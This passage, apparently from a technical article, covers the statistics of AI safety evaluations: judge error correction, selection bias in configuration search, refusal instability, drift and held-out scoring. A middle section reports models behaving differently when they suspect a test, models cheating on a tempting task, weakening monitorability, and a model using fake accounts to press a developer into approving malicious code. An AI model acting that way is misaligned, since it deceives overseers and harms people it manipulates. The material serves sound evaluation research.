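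For the judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 200 test items and labelled sets of 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses give a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for a perfect judge. Unlimited test items would lower it only to 1.7, because uncertainty about the judge would remain. The best division of the 200 labels, about 26 failures and 174 acceptable responses, would lower the 1.7 to 1.4, because an error in the estimated specificity affects nearly every response. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten responses of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

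The correction makes the winner's curse larger, because dividing by J enlarges the noise in each score along with the real differences. If twenty configurations all have a true failure rate of 5% and the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, the normal approximation to the winner's bias rises from 2.9 points with a perfect judge to 4.0 with this one. The winner's corrected failure rate is then about 1%. Estimating the error rates separately for each configuration adds more noise, because a configuration also looks safer when its few labels happen to make the judge seem more sensitive than it is.

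### Sharing one calibration

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every configuration saves money on human labels. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased even when the labelled responses come from a different mix than the test responses. However, they assume that the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether a response is acceptable, and not on which configuration wrote it.

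The reversal example violates this assumption. If the developer uses the average sensitivity of 65% for both configurations, the corrected failure rates are 6.2% for A and 4.6% for B. B's false lead grows from 1 point to 1.5. It would grow further with a weaker judge, because the correction would divide by a smaller J.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. The study compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Two other models judged the answers. The questions have known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was also known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with one column for each judge.

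| | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, true difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Biology, raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Biology, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, true difference | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics, raw verdicts | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Mathematics, shared calibration | −8.9 | −5.7 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared calibration made the estimated difference between the models about two to two and a half times as large, in the same wrong direction. All the estimates had 95% intervals that excluded zero, so an ordinary significance test would have supported the wrong conclusion.

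Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share the calibration, but failing to find one does little to show that sharing is safe. In the mathematics results, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet the shared calibration still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were nearly tied.

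This check is hard to carry out. If people label 200 responses from each configuration in the reversal example, they will find about ten failures from A and twelve from B. The estimated difference in sensitivity would average 30 points, with a standard error of 19 points, so the check would often miss a difference large enough to reverse the ranking.

Using separate calibration with the same correction avoided the confident errors in biology, but its intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

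estimate = failure rate in the labelled responses + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

The weight λ is the value that minimises the variance. If the judge is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, whereas the older correction becomes unstable. With the judge from the example and a true failure rate of 5%, λ is about 0.67 when the judge can grade unlimited responses. The standard error from 200 human labels then falls from 1.5 to 1.1 points. The gain is useful, but each configuration needs its own labels.

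PPI++ did well in mathematics, where it estimated differences of −0.4 to −0.9 points with intervals that included the true value. In biology it favoured the right model but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true gap of 4.8. These are knowledge questions with fairly poor judges, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about a typical safety test. The mechanism applies to any judge whose error rates depend on which model wrote the response.

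### Judges of harmful responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used safety judges with 6,642 human labels, 2,370 of them the researchers' own and 4,272 from a labelling company. The labels cover responses that four open-weight models, under several kinds of automated attack, gave to 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

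On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better than that on average. Their accuracy also depended on the model: for requests without any attack, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Moving the judge's cut-off would not have solved the problem. For one judge and one model, a measure of how well the scores separated harmful from harmless responses across all possible cut-offs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

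These accuracies were measured only on responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because having people label the far more numerous refusals would have used up the budget. They therefore do not describe an ordinary safety test, since StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample. The audit also provides good evidence about false alarms but does not show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, which matters most to a developer worried that a score is too high. The finding that best applies to other tests is that one judge's accuracy can differ by more than ten points between two models.

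The audit also found a selection effect within the tests. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of many responses. If each harmless response has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a hundred of them produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. The auditors corrected each measured success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate.

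### Adding more judges

A panel of judges reduces only the errors its members do not share. Arbuzov models a leaderboard of twenty equally good models, each scored by the average of several judges. Every judge has some lasting preference for or against each model, plus random noise, and the preferences of any two judges have a correlation ρ. If the preferences have standard deviation σ, the winner's overstatement can't fall below

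κ_K × σ × √ρ

however many judges there are. Arbuzov measures scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the pass rate divided by the failure rate. With σ = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1, a single judge overstates the winner by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated preferences reduce this to 0.66, but ten judges with a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and the limit is 0.89. At a true failure rate of 5%, an error of 0.89 corresponds to a measured rate of about 2.1%.

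Arbuzov chose these parameters for illustration, but the audit suggests that safety judges do share many mistakes. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. For the three judges with the clearest figures, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right. Comparing the judges with each other cannot reveal an error they all make, so the developer needs some responses with known correct verdicts.

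### Models that recognise a test

Even perfect verdicts give the wrong score if the system behaves differently in a test than in use. Many current models can recognise evaluations, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Take the true score to be the pass rate on the same requests in real use. Let a_test be the share of test items on which the model suspects a test, a_use the corresponding share in real use, and d the change in its pass rate when it suspects one. If d is the same in both settings, the systematic error is

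b = (a_test − a_use) × d

Suppose a model suspects a test on 90% of test items and 20% of real requests, and let d be the change in its score when it suspects a test. If d is zero, this source causes no systematic error. If d is 5 points, the error is 70% of that, or 3.5 points. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to measure d, but it does not show that the score is wrong.

Evaluation awareness has increased as models have become more capable, according to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Monitoring models in real use could reveal whether they behave differently than in evaluations, but monitoring is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying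 technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers expected.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports on whether awareness of being tested affects what the model does. As cheema describes, an investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In cheema's view, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% suggests that d is not zero on some items, but a developer can't use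 it to adjust a score. It also depends on the judge's accuracy.

Researchers can estimate d by changing only the model's belief that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The line doubled the newer model's lead from 23 points to 46, so an evaluation that is easy to recognise could greatly exaggerate the improvement between versions. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It used a single, rather obvious trap, and the models may have suspected a test even without the line, so neither condition measures behaviour in real use.

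The error can also go the other way, making models look less safe than they are in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in production. All six did worse in the evaluations, so b was negative. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

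This result is compatible with peralice's, since the tasks and models differ and the line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a developer cannot correct a score by assuming that models always behave better when they suspect a test. The size of the effect, and possibly its sign, varies between models, so selection favours models that the effect makes look safer. If a developer is choosing among twenty prompts on one model, the effect may be nearly the same for all of them and leave the choice unchanged. It is more likely to affect a choice between checkpoints or models, or between prompts if some make a test easier to recognise.

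During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI both have access to the systems, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training (a higher f) or awareness of the evaluation (a higher b). The two explanations can't be distinguished from the test scores alone.

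Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness in connection with fixed tests, which the company supplements with monitoring of training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. This tracking gives an estimate of b for systems already in use, but a developer choosing among twenty unreleased configurations has no production data for any of them.

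## When the noise differs between configurations or changes over time

The Gaussian process model behind most configuration searches makes three assumptions that people loosely call stationarity:

- The noise variance is the same for every configuration, which statisticians call homoscedasticity.
- A configuration's true score is the same whenever the developer tests it.
- The kernel k(x, x′) depends only on the difference x − x′, so a step of a given size matters equally everywhere in the search space.

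*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, uses the term "stationarity" only for the kernel. It warns that ignoring unequal noise or uneven behaviour can lead to wrong uncertainty estimates and poor decisions.

Each assumption needs a separate check. Repeated tests on one day show whether some configurations are noisier than others, a retest a month later shows whether scores have drifted, and tests of neighbouring configurations show whether behaviour changes abruptly between them. If a developer skips these checks and uses the model to estimate one noise level from all the scores, that estimate tends to include drift and abrupt changes, so the model shrinks every score too much.

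### How the noise depends on the pass rate and temperature

The standard error of a pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the rate p. On 200 items it takes these values:

| True score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.83 |
| 90% | 2.12 |
| 95% | 1.54 |
| 98% | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.70 |

Assuming a single noise level does little harm in the running example, where most true scores lie between 93% and 97%. But in a search where scores rise from 80% to 99%, the noise falls to a quarter of its starting value, so a model that uses one average level gives too much weight to the early scores and too little to the late ones.

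Developers often tune sampling temperature, which changes how much of the variance comes from the items and how much from the responses. With one response per item, temperature changes the total variance only if it changes the pass rate. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the variance came from the items at temperature 0.2 and from the responses at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

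The split between item luck and response luck matters when configurations share items, because only item luck cancels in a comparison. Suppose item luck has a correlation of 0.8 between any two configurations. In the running example, the standard error of the difference between two scores is then 1.15 points if responses contribute 10% of the variance and 1.80 points if they contribute 60%. High-temperature configurations therefore have more luck that other configurations don't share, which makes them more likely to win by chance.

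### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* measured this randomness in refusals. It gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B), at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counts as flipped if its five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label. The average flip rates given earlier, 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0, use this definition.

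Part of this is disagreement over partial answers. Pooled over all temperatures, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels. With two labels, 17.8% flipped if partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% if they counted as safe.

The study also estimated how often a single run gives the wrong label, but only for Llama 3.1 8B. The label of a single response differed from the majority label of all 20 responses for about 7.5% of requests (the paper's discussion section gives 7.6%). When the comparison was with the majority label of five responses at the same temperature, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.0.

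These errors concern individual requests. In the pass rate, mistakes in the two directions partly cancel. A safety score also shouldn't be based on the majority label. If a model answers a dangerous request in two runs out of five, a majority vote counts the request as safe, although 40% of users who send it would get a harmful answer. A developer who repeats a test should average the verdicts instead of taking a vote.

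The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much repetition would help. Where the five labels disagreed, about 30% of them were in the minority, so four-to-one and three-to-two splits were about equally common. The response variance was therefore at most about 0.05 per request at temperature 1.0 and 0.02 at temperature 0. The models refused 83% of requests on average, which implies a total variance of about 0.14. Variation between responses thus accounted for at most about a third of a single score's variance at temperature 1.0 and a seventh at temperature 0.

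This is less than Wang's results might suggest, because Wang compared pairs of models on the same capability questions, so much of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out. For a single safety score, adding new items usually helps more than repeating runs. The response noise is also concentrated in certain topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label), while none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

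### Zero failures in 50 items

If a configuration passes all 50 items of a short test, its calculated standard error is zero, so the model treats its 100% pass rate as exact. But a configuration with a true failure rate of 6% would pass all 50 items 4.5% of the time.

This also distorts the estimates for related configurations. With a group mean of 95% and a spread of 1 point, as before, an untested neighbour with a correlation of 0.8 has a posterior mean of 99.0%. With the correct standard error of 3.1 points, it would be 95.4%. The search stalls too, because nothing can beat a perfect incumbent. The new kind of configuration from the earlier example has an expected improvement of about 0.00003 points, compared with 0.27 against an incumbent at 96.0%. Noisy expected improvement can't correct this, because the perfect configuration scores 100% in every sampled list.

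Good but imperfect scores cause a milder form of the same error. Suppose a configuration with a true score of 95% happens to fail only 4 of 200 items. Its observed score of 98% gives a standard error of 0.99 points, while its true score gives 1.54. Using the smaller standard error raises the posterior mean from 95.9% to 96.5%. The model shrinks lucky configurations least because their noise estimates are too small.

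Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual error bar on simulated evaluations with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage can be far worse when the true pass rate is near 100%. With a true failure rate of 1% and 50 items, 61% of tests have no failures, and the interval contains the true rate only 39% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a flat prior. For 50 passes out of 50, both extend to a failure rate of about 7%.

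For the search model, the simplest fix is to calculate the variance from a smoothed rate. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the 50 passes gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a posterior mean of 96.0%. Using the group's average failure rate of 5% gives a standard error of 3.1 points and a posterior mean of 95.5%, which is better if the configurations are similar. If they differ widely, the developer can calculate each variance from the model's posterior mean, refit the model and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

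Another option is to transform the scores. HEBO, a Bayesian optimisation method that the tutorial recommends for unequal noise, uses similar transformations. For pass rates, the classic choice is the arcsine of √p, which has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) whatever the pass rate. This approximation is still unreliable near 0% or 100%. For 50 passes out of 50, the 95% range extends only to a failure rate of 1.9%.

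A binomial likelihood avoids the problem by using the counts directly. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) illustrate this with a company that wants to cut a cookie's calories while at least 95% of tasters still like it. A Gaussian process models a hidden function g(x), which can take any value, and Φ(g(x)) converts it to the share of tasters who like recipe x, which lies between 0 and 1. The number who like it then follows a binomial distribution.

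In a safety test, the chance of 50 passes out of 50 is 95% if the true score is 99.9%, 61% if it is 99%, 7.7% if it is 95% and 0.5% if it is 90%. The result is strong evidence against 90% but hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.9%. With the binomial distribution, the developer doesn't have to enter a standard error, but the posterior no longer has an exact formula, so the software has to approximate it or draw samples. The binomial distribution also assumes that items and responses are independent, so variation from related items or retraining needs an additional noise term.

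### Variation between training runs

When a configuration is a training recipe, its noise includes the differences between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, with five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested every checkpoint on the 440 unsafe instructions of SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, the model carried out between 73% and 82% of the instructions, depending on the seed. A range of 9 points across five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. This is the largest spread among dozens of comparisons, so it probably overstates the typical one.

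Fraser and colleagues also tested single checkpoints five times each at temperature 0.7. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones, so the noise differed between configurations.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with only 151 million parameters. Three training runs on identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 tests of whether the model describes its own identity correctly. If all three had the same true failure rate of 20%, chance would give a standard deviation of 2.8 failures, but the observed standard deviation is 7.5. The developers have since trained three seeds of every recipe and ignored one-point differences.

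The amount of noise depends on the measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes for Qwen3-8B over twelve epochs. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe responses but 8.0 points in the rate of refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A developer who sets a limit on wrong refusals should therefore estimate the noise in that measure separately.

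Adding items or responses does not reduce this variation, because a training seed affects all of a model's answers together. With R training runs that answer the same n items K times each, the variance of the average score is roughly

item variance/n + response variance/(n × K × R) + training variance/R

The table applies this to the running example, on the assumption that items and responses each contribute half of the usual variance and that retraining adds a standard deviation of 1.54 points. Every row after the first uses 2,000 responses.

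| Test | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One training run, 200 items, one response each | 2.18 |
| One run, 200 items, ten responses each | 1.92 |
| One run, 2,000 items, one response each | 1.62 |
| Ten runs, the same 200 items | 1.24 |
| Ten runs, 200 new items for each | 0.69 |

Retraining a large model ten times is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead proposes using the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints in a single run. These checkpoints share a starting point and a data order, so this measure may miss differences that only a new seed would show.

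If a developer will release one of the tested checkpoints, every seed is another configuration to choose from. Five seeds for each of twenty recipes make a pool of 100 configurations, which raises κ_K from 1.87 to 2.51.

### Modelling unequal noise during the search

Unequal noise affects which configuration wins. Suppose all twenty configurations have a true score of 95%, but ten are recipes whose retraining noise raises their standard error from 1.54 to 3 points. Under a normal approximation, the winner is one of the ten noisier configurations 88% of the time.

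If the developer knows the noise variances, the fix is easy, because the Gaussian process formulas accept a separate variance for each score. Zhou and colleagues use separate variances, and their theoretical guarantee for corrected expected improvement covers known, unequal noise variances. In the example, with a true spread of 1 point, a noisy configuration that scores 99% has a posterior mean of 95.4%, while a less noisy one that scores 97% has a posterior mean of 95.6% and therefore ranks higher.

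Training variance is usually unknown. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (2021) introduced RAHBO, which learns the variance during the search. It tests each configuration k times, then fits one Gaussian process to the means of the results and another to their variances. The second process is necessary because a variance estimated from a few repeats is very unreliable. If the errors are normal, its relative standard error is √(2/(k − 1)), or 141% for two repeats, 71% for five and 32% for twenty.

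Repeating every configuration twenty times wastes runs on bad ones. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies the number of repeats between 2 and 20. It stops testing a configuration once an optimistic estimate of its value is no better than a pessimistic estimate of the best earlier one. In tests on 19 combinations of reinforcement-learning algorithm and task, using 512 configurations with 50 training runs each, the method ranked best overall and did significantly better than RAHBO with twenty repeats. But it beat both the two-repeat and the twenty-repeat versions of RAHBO on only 7 of the 19 combinations. The paper's proof assumes that the number of repeats is fixed before the results arrive, which the stopping rule violates.

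Both methods maximise the mean minus α times the variance, where α expresses how much the developer dislikes risk. This is awkward for safety scores because the ranking can depend on the units. Suppose recipe A averages 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, and recipe B averages 95% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With α = 1 and scores in percentage points, the values are 92.0 for A and 94.75 for B, so B ranks higher. With the scores as proportions, they are 0.9596 and 0.9500, so A ranks higher.

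Che and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and add that the objective does not directly target the chance of failure. A developer who plans to retrain before release could calculate that chance instead. If the lowest acceptable true score is 94%, a new run of A falls below it 16% of the time and a new run of B 2%.

### Changes over time

A developer who tests a model through a provider's interface may be testing a different system from one week to the next. The provider can update the model, its hidden instructions or its filters, even if the developer keeps the same prompt and settings. The judge can change too, especially if it is also a hosted model.

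If the evaluation changes during testing, the developer tends to select a configuration tested after the most favourable change. Suppose twenty configurations have equal true scores, and a new judge introduced after the first ten tests raises all later scores by 2 points. If errors are normal and independent, one of the last ten configurations gets the highest score about 94% of the time.

Two points is a modest shift for a change of judge. *The Instability of Safety* had two judges label the same 35,005 responses with the same instructions. Llama 3.1 70B counted 87.0% of them as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku 80.4%. A developer who switched from one judge to the other halfway through a search would see a drop of 6.6 points without any change in the responses. (Which judge is right is the question of systematic error from the previous section.)

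Setting the temperature to 0 does not make results reproducible either. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests at temperature 0, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%, probably because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in batches. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also gave mixed labels in 9 of the 154 cases where all five of Qwen's responses were identical. This variation is ordinary noise as long as the hardware and software stay the same, but an upgrade to either can cause a lasting shift in the results.

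To detect drift, the developer can retest a fixed reference configuration with every batch. Ax's status_quo option does this by adding the current configuration to every trial. If the reference's score drops by 2 points, the other scores in that batch have probably dropped too, and the developer can add 2 points to them before comparing them with earlier batches.

The correction adds noise of its own. If the reference answers the same 200 items each time and half of its variance comes from responses, the difference between two of its scores has a standard error of 1.54 points, so only shifts of about 3 points or more stand out clearly. Detecting a 1-point shift with 80% probability would take about 3,700 items. An unlucky result for the reference also makes every configuration in its batch look better than it is, so the reference should get more responses than the other configurations.

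A single reference shows only changes that affect all configurations alike. An update that helps short prompts and harms long ones could leave the reference's score unchanged, so two or three dissimilar references are safer. A reference that passes almost every item is a poor choice, because its score has little room to rise. Keeping all the old responses helps to find the cause of a change. If a judge grades the stored responses differently than before, the judge has changed. If it grades them the same but new responses score differently, the model has probably changed.

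### Time-varying Gaussian process bandits

For gradual drift, the model can discount old scores. In 2016 Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher described a time-varying version of the Gaussian process bandit, a search that is judged by its regret in every round. The true scores, measured from the group mean, change between rounds by

f_t = √(1 − ε) × f_(t−1) + √ε × g_t

where g_t is a fresh draw from the same Gaussian process and ε sets the speed of change. The true scores of one configuration d rounds apart then have a correlation of (1 − ε)^(d/2), and the model multiplies the ordinary kernel by this factor.

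With ε = 0.05 and one round per day, the correlation after two weeks is 0.70. A configuration that scored 98.4% two weeks ago now has a posterior mean of 95.7% instead of 96.0%, and its posterior standard deviation has risen from 0.84 to 0.92 points.

Drift also puts a lower limit on regret. Suppose a developer knows yesterday's true scores of K unrelated configurations exactly and picks yesterday's best. The best true score today exceeds the mean by κ_K × s on average, while yesterday's best exceeds it by only √(1 − ε) times as much. The expected regret is therefore

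κ_K × s × (1 − √(1 − ε))

in every round. For twenty configurations with s = 1 point and ε = 0.05, this is 0.05 points. It is small, but it never shrinks, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Without drift, a good method's average regret per round goes to zero. If the developer's exact knowledge is two weeks old, the expected regret is 0.56 points.

A developer preparing a release cares more about the regret of the final choice than about regret during the search. Retesting a shortlist shortly before release removes most of the harm from relying on old data. Gradual discounting is also the wrong model for a sudden update. After one, the developer should treat the earlier scores as coming from a different but related system.

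### Abrupt changes in behaviour

The common kernels assume that true scores vary equally fast everywhere. *Bayesian Optimization Across the Spectrum of Knowledge* (Hvarfner, 2025) describes an extension that gives each setting its own length scale. Temperature can then matter more than a filter threshold, but a threshold step from 0.50 to 0.52 still counts the same as one from 0.90 to 0.92.

Filters can easily break this assumption. Suppose a classifier gives each harmful request a danger score, and the filter blocks everything above a threshold. If one family of requests makes up a tenth of the items and all of them score between 0.90 and 0.92, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 lets the whole family through. The safety score can then fall by up to 10 points, even though earlier steps of the same size barely changed it.

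Prompts can behave in the same way. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction barely changes the text but may reverse its effect. There is little evidence on how often small edits cause large jumps in safety. Fraser and colleagues list system prompts, templates and prompt variations among the factors that earlier work found to affect safety scores, but do not measure how abrupt the effects are. Changes to training data can also cause large jumps. The developers of *ufakzeka-1* found that scores moved when they added a class of examples that had been missing entirely. In one case, refusals of unfamiliar requests rose from 34 of 64 to all 64.

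One length scale can't suit both the flat regions and the jump. If it is long, the model's standard deviations are too small near the jump. In the earlier example, two thresholds both scored 98%, and the untested threshold midway between them had a posterior mean of 96.3% and a standard deviation of 0.81 points. If that threshold's true score were 85%, the score would be 14 standard deviations below the prediction.

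If the length scale is short, the model makes little use of neighbours. Two tested neighbours with a correlation of 0.8 reduced the winner's posterior standard deviation from 0.84 to 0.72 points. With half the length scale, that correlation drops to 0.41 and the standard deviation falls only to 0.81 points.

The scores may not be enough to determine the right length scale. Hvarfner gives an example in which different combinations of noise level and length scale are competing explanations of the same data. This is less of a problem with pass rates, because the binomial formula gives most of the noise variance, leaving less to estimate.

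Where behaviour changes faster in a known part of the range, the developer can stretch that part before fitting the model. On a log-odds scale, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is about ten times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.54. In 2014, Snoek and colleagues proposed learning such a stretch from the data, which they called input warping. Other methods, such as the one in *Bayesian Optimization for Inhomogeneous Functions via Locally Adaptive Kernels* (2026), let the kernel vary across the space. HEBO also addresses uneven behaviour. All of these need enough tests near the change to learn where it is, and a search with twenty or fifty configurations may not have them.

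A simpler safeguard is to give every configuration a deviation of its own that it does not share with its neighbours:

k(x, x′) = s₁² × (smooth kernel) + s₂² × 1{x = x′}

Unlike measurement noise, this deviation is part of the true score, so repeated tests of the same configuration estimate it instead of averaging it away. If it accounts for half the variance in true scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the posterior standard deviation of an untested configuration stays at or above 0.71 points, however many neighbours the developer tests. Even this uncertainty is too small to allow for a fall of 10 points, so before releasing a filter, the developer should test thresholds just above and below the chosen one, especially if the classifier's danger scores may shift slightly in use.

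## Reporting a score for the winner that can be trusted

A developer can get an unbiased score for the winner by testing it again on held-out items that played no part in the choice. The developer can then publish this score instead of the one from the selection set.

### One fresh test

Let J be the winner on the selection set and y′_J its score on the held-out set. Once the selection data are in, J is one particular configuration, and the held-out items have no connection with the luck that helped it win. With unbiased noise, therefore,

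E[y′_J − f_J | selection data] = 0

Unlike the posterior mean, the result doesn't require a prior. It also holds regardless of how the earlier search was done, even if the selection set was reused for weeks. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit was a test of this kind.

In the original example of twenty equal configurations, the developer should publish only the winner's result on fresh items, which is on average 10 failures in 200, or 5%. Adding the winner's average of 4.7 failures on the selection set gives 14.7 in 400, or 3.7%, which still contains half of the bias.

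For a 95% interval that extends h to each side of the score, the held-out set needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

items. At a true score of 95%, an interval of ±2 points takes about 460 items, ±1 point about 1,800 and ±0.5 points about 7,300. Very low failure rates take many items even when nothing goes wrong. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 items without a single failure, and a configuration with a true failure rate of 0.2% achieves that only 55% of the time.

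If items are scarce, the held-out items have to be taken from the selection set, which makes the choice of configuration worse. The table shows this for the running example, with a true spread of 1 point and 200 items in total.

| Items for choosing | Items for scoring | Winner's average true score | Regret (points) | Standard error of the fresh score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 96.0% | 0.85 | no fresh score |
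| 150 | 50 | 95.9% | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.8% | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 150 | 95.6% | 1.29 | 1.7 |

An even split raises regret by about a quarter of a point, and the fresh score is still too imprecise to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 7% one. The tradeoff is much better when items are plentiful and responses are the main cost, because only the winner has to answer the held-out items. With 4,000 responses, the developer can use 3,000 to choose a configuration (150 for each candidate) and 1,000 to score the winner. Regret then rises by only 0.1 points, and the fresh score has a standard error of 0.6 points.

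The selection and test sets must be separate, so if a suite contains ten wordings of one dangerous request, all ten belong in the same set. Separating the sets does not remove the effect of a judge's blind spot, because the test relies on verdicts being correct on average. The score describes the system on the day of the test, so drift limits how long it stays valid.

### How a held-out set wears out

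A held-out set loses its value when the developer acts on its results and then uses it again. Suppose the developer releases a winner only if it fails at most six of 200 held-out items, and otherwise searches for another winner and tests it on the same items. If every winner has a true failure rate of 5%, each has a 12% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one of five winners passes, and the developer then publishes a failure rate of 3% or less for a configuration whose true rate is 5%.

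Two methods from 2015 slow this down by revealing less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which compares a configuration's scores on the selection and held-out sets. If the scores are close, the developer sees only the selection score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the held-out score with a little random noise added. The method allows only a fixed number of these noisy scores.

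With a threshold of 2 points, the method returns 96.5% for a configuration that scores 96.5% on the selection set and 95.5% on the held-out set. For one that scores 98.5% on the selection set and 95% on the held-out set, it returns a score near 95%. The method also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single held-out item much affects what the developer learns. At a fixed accuracy, the number of questions the method can answer can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, and the number of held-out scores it can reveal can grow with the square of that size.

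Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and watch a public leaderboard. If a submission beats the previous best score by at least a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the entrant learns only that the submission did not improve on the previous best by that much.

This would have prevented most of the 4-point gain from luck in the earlier example of twenty harmless edits. With a step of 1 point, which is twice the standard deviation of an edit's effect, only 2.3% of edits would be accepted, and the expected gain from luck would fall to about 0.5 points. But the developer would also miss every real improvement smaller than 1 point.

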